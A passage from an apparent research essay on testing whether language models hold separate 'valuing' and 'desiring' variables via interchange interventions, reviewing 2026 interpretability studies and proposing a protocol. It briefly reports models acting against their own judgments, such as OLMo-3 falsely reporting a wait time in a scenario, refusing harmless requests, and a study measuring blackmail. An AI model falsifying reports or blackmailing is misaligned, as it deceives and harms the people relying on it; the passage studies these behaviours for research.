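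Comparing hidden states might help choose between models that both pass. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) consider two networks equivalent if their hidden states resemble each other about as closely as those of networks known to share an algorithm. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks.

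A researcher could compare a language model with reference networks for V and D in the same way. This would probably help distinguish the two-system model from the recoded rival, because E is not a linear function of V and D. It might not help with the verdict-only model, which can hold the same information in its hidden states and differ only in how later layers use it.

### A different model for different prompts

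A network may also follow different models on different inputs. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, no partial sum that Pîslar and colleagues tested fit every input, so they built combined models, which assign some inputs to one of several simpler models and the rest to the trivial model. A combined model is a stronger hypothesis when it assigns more inputs to non-trivial models.

In a second task, GPT-2 small worked out the truth value of short logical expressions. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, the single models covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combined model covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every model covered all the inputs.

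The protocol for V and D has a pass mark of 80% too. Suppose a network keeps V and D apart on 60% of the prompts and has only an inseparable M on the other 40%, and count only swaps between prompts of the same kind. When the researcher swaps D, an inseparable M gives the predicted answer half the time. The network's lowest scores are then

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

and it just passes.

Such a network could still have two systems, since people aren't in conflict about everything they do either. But the researcher should say which prompts the claim covers. Some subset of prompts will do well by chance, so the researcher should describe the group independently of the swap results, for example as "choices about health", and then check that the two-system model fits new prompts of that kind.

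### Two directions or two systems

V and D might be separate variables on every prompt and still be computed by the same components, since one component can write to a hidden state along several directions. For example, one group of components might rate an option against any list of criteria. It could rate the walk against the agent's goals and write the result along V, and rate it against the agent's tastes and write the result along D. The network would still pass every swap, because either value could be replaced without changing the other. But if the group stopped working, V and D would fail together.

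Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that separable directions are enough for modularity. Their standard is double dissociation, a concept from neuroscience: damage to one part of a system impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

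In one type of network, most neurons contributed about equally to both tasks. Removing the neurons most associated with each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing learned subspaces instead gave a score of 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a more general linear map. The researchers conclude that the network has modules, but that these are not aligned with individual neurons.

Sharing neurons is a poor reason to deny that a network has two systems. Watson described the valuational and motivational systems as sets of considerations and expected them to overlap, so his definition doesn't require separate machinery. If goals affect the verdict through V and tastes affect the choice through D, the network has two sets of considerations with different roles, and one could say that this is all Watson required.

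The case against treating two separable variables as two systems starts with Watson's account, which also allows appetite to fade while judgment stays the same. That claim is about a change to a whole source of motivation. A swap changes the value of D on one prompt but not the process that computes it. With a single rating group, judgment would fade too, which is what should happen if Lewis was right that valuing is a kind of desire.

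The experiments by Saha and colleagues don't settle this. Their two tasks ran on separate trials, whereas V and D are ratings of the same option in one decision. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they evaluated each subspace by checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbors in it shared the right property. This shows what the subspaces encode, but not what the network could still do without them.

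Double dissociations can also occur without separate systems. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one route and one mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were just the extremes of normal variation in its performance. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the two cleanest could mistake such extremes for evidence of separate systems. Unequal use of shared parts is another cause. In one reading network, every word depended on the same two sets of connections, but concrete words relied more on one set and abstract words on the other, so damage to each set produced a different deficit.

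### Stricter criteria for separate systems

In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), the psychologist Saul Sternberg defines two parts of a process as modules if each can change without the other. The evidence is a pair of factors, one that influences only the first part and one that influences only the second. Each part must stay the same at every level of the factor that isn't supposed to affect it. For example, a change that affects only V must leave D unchanged whether or not the walk is attractive.

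The cues w and l seem to be such a pair, since w changes V and l changes D. But any network that keeps both cues will respond to them this way. Sternberg's modules are processes, so a better test would change how the network computes V or D. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of the network to rate rest above fitness, and another to dislike company. In the first copy, the verdicts should change on the relevant prompts, while the choices with k = 0 stay the same. In the second, those choices should change but not the verdicts. The researcher would also have to use swaps to confirm that the training changed V or D, not just the words the network uses for its answers.

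Sternberg's criterion needs measures that are each sensitive to one part, or a known rule for how the parts combine. In the two-system model, the verdict measures V alone, and the choice with k = 0 measures D alone. If a network blended V and D in every choice, the researcher would also have to establish the blending rule. *How to discover modules in mind and brain (2011)*, a comment on later work by Sternberg, points out that experimenters often want to infer the number of modules from a pattern in the data. A pattern that two modules would produce isn't enough to show that there are two if one module could produce it too.

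Strict separate modifiability may also be too demanding. On Watson's account, valuing something also means wanting it to some degree, so a change in an agent's standards should shift its desires a little. The economist Herbert Simon (1962) describes a looser kind of independence in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

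His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others. The whole building takes days to even out. Over that longer period, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens.

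For V and D, this suggests that D may depend on V's value but not on how that value came about. A steep walk for someone who wants to get fitter and a gentle walk for someone who wants to rest both give V = 1, so they should have the same effect on D. The short run could be the processing of the prompt, and the long run could be a written answer in which each new word can influence the next. Simon notes that how many systems qualify depends on how weak the interactions have to be, so the researcher should fix a limit in advance. For example, disabling the components behind V may change D by at most a tenth as much as it changes V.

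A third criterion is that different circuits produce V and D. The circuits have to meet somewhere before the output, since both variables affect the choice, so the criterion applies only upstream of that point. Tracing one circuit for each variable and comparing their components is risky, because Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits for a single function. Two circuits might share no components only because the researcher picked a convenient pair. A better test is to disable the components of one circuit and check that the other variable still works, though a backup circuit could take over from a shared one and hide the overlap.

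The next table applies the criteria to three imagined networks. In the second, V slightly raises D, as Watson would expect.

| Criterion | One shared rating group | Two groups, V slightly raises D | Two fully separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and D can be swapped separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate modifiability | Probably not | In one direction only | Yes |
| Near-decomposability | No | Yes | Yes |
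| Different upstream circuits | No | Yes | Yes |

The swaps give the same result for all three. Near-decomposability seems to fit Watson's view best, because by that criterion the second network counts as two systems and the first does not. Someone who cares only about the roles of V and D could reasonably say the first network has two systems too, but shouldn't expect its desires to fade while its judgments stay the same.

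### What V and D stand for

The swaps test what V and D do, but the researcher chooses their names. The researcher could rename V "what the person asking would approve of" and D "what a character like this usually does" without changing the model's four rules or any score.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents some property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

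The trouble with the information condition is that V may carry information about several properties at once. In the walk prompts, a walk that meets the agent's standards is often one that other people would approve of as well. The researcher needs prompts on which the candidates differ:

| Agent's goal | Asker's view of walking | Agent's standards | Asker's approval | Common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
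| Get fitter | Good for you | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Get fitter | A waste of time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do as little as possible | Good for you | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do as little as possible | A waste of time | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the last three columns gives the values V should take if it tracks that column's property. If V takes the values 1, 0, 1, 0, it represents the asker's approval, and calling it valuing would be a mistake.

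D needs a similar test. If it is a desire, it should change when the walk loses what made it attractive, for example because the friends have cancelled. If the network still picks the walk because the prompt mentions friends, D is closer to a habit.

Successful swaps satisfy the second condition, use, provided they work through a pathway that the network normally uses. They also seem to satisfy the third, misrepresentation. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a variable records whether two faces have the same expression. If both are smiling and someone sets the variable to "different", it misrepresents the faces, and the system gives the wrong answer. A researcher can do the same to V, but also to almost any other variable that affects an output, so this version of the condition excludes very little. The network's own mistakes are better evidence. If it misclassifies a steep route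 as gentle, V should have the wrong value, and the verdict should be wrong in the corresponding way.

The three conditions can't make up for weak evidence about structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that even the second matching circuit meets all three once its variables are re-described. By that standard, the recoded rival represents D, although it stores only V and E. So the conditions can help decide what V stands for only after other evidence has shown that the network has a V.

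### Whose values they are

Geiger, Harding and Icard derive an inner state's meaning from its causal role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have a meaning. What V represents therefore depends largely on what the verdict means. If the network is stating its own judgment when it names the walk as best, V may be part of that judgment. If it is predicting what the agent in the prompt would say, V represents the agent's standards.

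The second reading is hard to avoid in the walk example, because the prompt supplies both the standards and the attractions. A novelist writing about someone torn between a walk and the television has to keep track of what the character values and what the character wants, and could probably change either one without changing the other. The novelist might not care about walks at all. A language model could pass the whole test in the same way.

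The same difference appears in the condition on misrepresentation. If V represents the standards of the agent in the prompt, it can get those standards wrong. It is less clear what V could get wrong if it is the network's own valuing, because valuing a walk means having an attitude towards it, which is different from having a correct belief about someone's attitude. The three conditions concern what a state represents, so meeting them cannot establish that the network itself has the attitude.

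Values learned from human text can still be the network's own, just as people learn most of their values from others and the values are still theirs. Whether they are the network's own depends on the role that V plays in its conduct. To test this, a researcher could offer the network a choice that affects what it does next, such as which of two tasks to work on, with no character and no stated standards, and then copy V from the walk prompts into this choice. If the swap changes both which task the network calls better and which one it starts when the prompt tells it to act on its judgment, the network doesn't use V only to describe characters.

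The researcher should also ask the network what most people would say is best. If swapping V changes this answer as much as it changes the network's own verdict, V may represent common opinion, which the network repeats when asked for a verdict. If the verdict and the choice of task change but the answer about most people stays the same, the case that V represents the network's own valuing is much stronger.

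One might object that a language model has no conduct of its own, because it always writes as some character, even if only the usual helpful assistant. If so, the network's own values could only be those of its default character. We would then need to ask whether V still guides the network's behavior when nobody has assigned it a character, and whether the standards in V stay the same across conversations.

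## What experiments on language models show so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses interchange interventions to fit separate valuing and desiring variables to a language model, but several groups have done parts of one. Some found models whose actions contradict their verdicts, and others found directions in the hidden state that control choices.

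### Verdicts that don't match choices

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested models on 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait. It was 38 minutes, but the hospital will lose a bonus that pays for Dana's job unless the reported figure is below 30. In one kind of run, the model reads about Dana in the third person, reasons about what Dana should do, and names an option. In another, the model is put in Dana's place and replies with only the letter of an option. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

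Each scenario has a twin without the incentive. The twins serve as a control because the model reasons before judging but not before acting, which could by itself make its judgments and actions disagree. In 19% of the scenarios selected using its own actions, OLMo-3 usually took an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the twins. Among pairs where both versions gave a result, the difference was 10 percentage points (confidence interval 0 to 19). A measure based on answer probabilities gave a smaller but clearer difference of 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

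Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgment, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base weights, showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. The gap therefore depends partly on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These scenarios would make good conflict prompts, but the evidence is behavioural, so a one-system model could still explain it.

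Preferences can also fail to affect how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. The scores predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if their entry won.

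Blind AI judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, and the difference was not reliable for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28, so the tasks left room for better work. The lack of a reliable difference between high- and low-ranked outcomes looks like the verdict-only model, in which an evaluation affects only what a network says. But the models may not have treated the promised funding as real, and working harder is a different output from picking an option.

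*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations that at first seem to show the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's result, and an experiment that fits that result fairly well. Five models rated their motivation for many tasks from 0 to 100, and in separate sessions chose between pairs of tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Ratings given before a task also correlated with the judged quality of the work, at 0.33, but this could be because models give low ratings to tasks they do badly, such as counting to a billion. In the experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the framing. Discouraging messages made the work worse, but encouraging ones had mixed effects.

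The ratings also bear on whether models separate value from attraction. Ratings of a task's interest, challenge and value rose and fell together, and Nahum and colleagues call this factor "want". A second factor, "able", combined mastery and fear. Value and interest fell under the same factor, so neither factor corresponds to V or D. The models might have a single evaluation for value and interest, but the researchers chose the tasks for variety, not to set value against interest, so the two ratings had little chance to differ.

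The format of the questions may also cause a mismatch. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined how the agreement between stated and revealed preferences depends on whether models may answer "equal preference" or "depends". A forced choice can make an indifferent model appear to have a preference. A test for V and D should therefore offer the same answer options for the verdict and the choice.

### Judging harm and refusing

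Assistant models usually refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes accept them or refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these mistakes to separate a model's judgment of harm from its decision to refuse. The study examined Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn.

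One study compared hidden states at two tokens, the last of the request and the last of the whole prompt. At each token and layer, it averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. It then checked which average was closer to the states for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, and the refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, this pattern reversed, so the states grouped requests mainly by whether the model refused them instead of mainly by harm. The study also extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and found that they were distinct.

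This is the closest published parallel to separate V and D representations, and the mistakes serve as conflict prompts. But the refusal state may be the choice itself rather than a desire that competes with a judgment. The chain model would also fit if the later state is computed from the earlier one on most requests and from something else, such as alarming wording, on the rest. Comparing averages cannot distinguish these possibilities.

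*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds that the model's encoding of moral content and its refusal decision may have different origins. A probe could already read moral content perfectly before post-training, whereas the refusal decision came largely from post-training. Different origins would be consistent with separate valuing and desiring systems, but the evidence about moral content comes only from a probe.

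### Why steering is weaker evidence than swapping

Most experiments that intervene on a model's values or preferences use steering. The researcher adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If v has length one, an interchange intervention along the same direction gives

h′ = h_b + [v · (h_s − h_b)]v

Swapping and steering along v both leave everything at right angles to v unchanged. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes this property in its definition of DAS. However, a swap gives the state a position along v taken from a real run, while steering adds the same amount regardless of where the state started.

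In the earlier two-number example, a swap moved the base from 2.6 to the source's position of 1.6 along V's direction, and the high-level model predicts the result. Steering with α = 4 instead moves the base to 6.6, a position the network may never reach by itself and about which the high-level model makes no prediction.

Now suppose that steering along one direction changes only the verdict, and steering along another changes only the choice. It is tempting to call the directions V and D. But consider a network with a single score m, which is 1 when it favours the walk and −1 when it favours television:

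verdict = walk if m + p > 0, otherwise television
choice = walk if m + q > 0, otherwise television

Here p and q are positions along two other directions, and both are 0 on every ordinary prompt. On these prompts, the network always picks the option it names as best. When m = −1, adding 2 to p changes only the verdict, and adding 2 to q changes only the choice. Steering therefore produces two separate effects even though the network has only one system. Swapping p or q does nothing, because both are 0 in the base and the source, so these directions fail the swap test. A trained alignment map could still join p to m as a parasite feature, so the swap test needs its controls too.

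Separate steering effects also don't show that k determines whether the choice follows V or D.

### Values from training and values from prompts

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used steering to compare the values a model expresses by default with those it is prompted to express. They took ten values, such as benevolence and power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For each value, they averaged the hidden states over responses that expressed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. This gave an intrinsic vector when the model had no instruction about values, and a prompted vector when it was instructed to prioritise the value.

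The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's value scores, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, minus its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, minus its overlap with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

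The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value partly overlap, and the shared part seems to carry the value's meaning. Across the ten values, the shared directions roughly formed the circle in Schwartz's theory, where compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones are opposite. The part unique to the intrinsic vectors made responses more varied. The part unique to the prompted vectors was similar across values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, and Han and colleagues found that it made the model follow instructions more closely.

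This distinction is between two sources of a value, and it doesn't match the one between valuing and desiring. Both vectors change the model's statements about its values, which are closer to verdicts than to choices. The result still matters for a V and D test because the walk prompts also supply the agent's standards as text, so V's coordinates could partly hold a general tendency to follow instructions. Swaps between prompts with different values of k would help detect this, since swapping V's coordinates should not transfer k.

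### A direction that controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) have come closest to finding D, with the preference vector in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which one each model chose to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden state at the end of a task prompt. The probe's weights are the preference vector. For Gemma, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of tasks it had not been trained on.

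Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As they raised the steering strength from its most negative value to its most positive, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Steering with random directions had no effect. In Qwen, the probe predicted scores even better than in Gemma, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering shifted the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at the same strength.

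They also ran a true interchange intervention on Gemma. They showed it the same two tasks in both orders and copied the state of the token that ends the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying the state at every layer flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. In a follow-up, the copied state flipped about 84% of choices when the recipient prompt had the same tasks, and about 31% when both of its tasks were unrelated to the originals. Part of the state therefore encodes something like "take the second one", a decision about position rather than a desire for a particular task. Since the swap replaced the whole state, it also could not separate V from D.

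Removing the preference vector from Gemma's hidden states left the model's usual choice unchanged on 98–99% of pairs, while removing a random direction left it unchanged on 75–96%. Gemma can therefore choose without this vector, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. So Gilg and colleagues claim that a preference vector exists, but not that it is unique.

The vector may not be purely a desire either. It separates true statements from false ones, and it affects Gemma's ethical warnings. When a routine business request contained a hidden ethical problem, positive steering on the relevant passage suppressed the warning. When the passage was harmless, negative steering made Gemma warn about it 49% of the time, up from 0% without steering. A warning is close to a verdict, and under the two-system model, changing D should not change the verdict. Either the probe captured a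 mixture of V and D, which is likely if Gemma mostly prefers the tasks it thinks are better, or Gemma has a single evaluation instead of separate V and D.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used a design between steering and swapping. A model first wrote short passages about visits to two meaningless "zones". The researchers then had the model reprocess the same text. During one zone's passages only, they steered it along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant states. They switched the steering off before the model chose a zone. In five of seven models, positive steering still reliably made the model choose that zone more often, and negative steering less often, though the visible text was identical.

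The model was not being steered when it chose, so it must have used what it had stored about the zone. This is better evidence than ordinary steering, but the stored state came from an added vector, not a real prompt. The effect was also about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and the model's predictions of what a third person would choose shifted as much as its own choices. The stored state therefore looks more like a judgment that the zone is good than like the model's own attraction to it.

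### Valence is not yet motivation

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews three studies of functional valence, meaning states that play the causal role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings whether or not the system feels anything. Williams concludes that the studies found graded internal states that respond sensibly to circumstances and influence behaviour. However, Williams found only weak evidence that these states motivate language models the way pleasure and displeasure normally motivate animals, by making them seek more or less of something.

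In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards happiness and steering towards sadness both reduced blackmail, so whether the emotion was positive or negative could not explain the effect. In another study, models tended to end conversations that they rated as less happy. But the researchers did not intervene on any internal state, and the models might just have learned which conversations are inappropriate.

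None of the three studies tested whether a model would act to change its own state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. Berg and Kaiser tested this in OLMo-2-32B. The model regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger and more often than it removed random vectors. But it did not seek out positive steering, so the study found only half of the expected pattern, and in only one model.

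Williams calls the work by Gilg and colleagues the strongest evidence so far for a common scale that drives choices between options, but notes that removing the vector changed little. Such a scale need not be valence, because a chess player can keep track of who is winning without enjoying it. Valence should not be equated with D either, since liking and wanting can occur separately in mammals and depend on different brain networks. For example, a person can think a walk is good and want to go, but not enjoy it.

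In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) found a small set of "value neurons" that predict how likely the model is to succeed, and "dopamine neurons" that track how this prediction changes from one step to the next. The word "value" can be misleading here because it refers to expected success, which can be high even for something the model's standards rate as worthless. These neurons are therefore not candidates for V without further evidence.

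### Turning the preference-vector study into a full test

The study by Gilg and colleagues is the best starting point because Gemma does the task it picks, and interventions on its hidden states can change that choice. The study lacks a separate V, a verdict, and prompts on which V and D disagree.

Suppose the tasks are a proof and a poem, one due today and the other next month. The prompt first states a standard ("urgent work should come first" or "long-term work should come first") and a taste ("you love maths and find poetry tedious", or the reverse), then lists the two tasks with their deadlines. V records which task meets the standard, so the network has to combine the standard with the deadlines. D records which task appeals to the agent, so the network has to combine the taste with the subjects. The next sentence is either an instruction to do the task the agent thinks is more worth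 doing (k = 1) or something irrelevant (k = 0). The last sentence is either a question about which task is more worth doing or an instruction to pick one and do it. In both cases the model answers without reasoning first, to avoid the imbalance in Reblitz-Richardson's design.

The researcher then trains one rotation with separate blocks for V and D. A sensible place to search first is the end of the second task's description, in layers 17 to 26, where steering worked. If copying the whole state there doesn't transfer the answers, the search should cover all the tokens of both tasks. Distinguishing the chain model from the two-system model requires a second search at the last token before the question.

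The order of the tasks has to vary, because Gemma partly stores its choice as a position. Suppose that in the base the proof comes first, V favours the proof, D favours the poem, and k = 0. In the source the poem comes first, V favours the poem, D favours the proof, and k = 0. Before any swap, the base verdict is the proof and the choice is the poem. Swapping D's block then has a different result for each thing the block might hold:

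| What D's block holds | Verdict | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal of each task | Proof | Proof |
| The position to pick | Proof | Poem |
| One undivided evaluation | Poem | Proof |

The verdict-only, chain and recoded rivals also need their own searches, with both k = 0 and k = 1. As an extra check, the preference vector should lie mostly within D's block if it represents desire. If it extends well into V's block, that would explain why it affects ethical warnings.

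Three controls from these studies are worth adding to those in the protocol. The first, twins without the taste sentence, would show how much mismatch the two questions produce by themselves. The second, an explicit order to pick the less worthwhile task, would show how large a mismatch the test can register. The third swaps D between prompts whose tasks are equally urgent and equally appealing. Models can favour one answer even when several are right, as *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes for numbers. The swap should not change the choice, so if it does, the block also carries an arbitrary bias.

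The researcher should also remove D's whole block, not just one direction, and check whether choices with k = 0 get worse. Running the search on Qwen would show whether swaps work where steering failed.

The test could easily stop at the behavioural screen, before any of this. The protocol requires at least half of the wordings to produce the expected answers, including choices that go against the verdict. Even after selection, OLMo-3 acted against its judgment most of the time in only 19% of scenarios. Gemma's choices respond to prompts such as "you adore cheese", but may not when a stated standard points the other way. A small pilot with a few hundred wordings would settle this, and if Gemma nearly always follows the standard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a reasonable alternative.

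Because the prompts state tastes and standards, this experiment tests a character that Gemma plays. The utility scores allow a second round without a character. The researcher would look for pairs of tasks where Gemma, given no description of itself, reliably names one task as more worth doing but picks the other. Copying V and D from those prompts into the first set, with the rotation frozen, would test whether Gemma uses the same two variables when it chooses as its default assistant.
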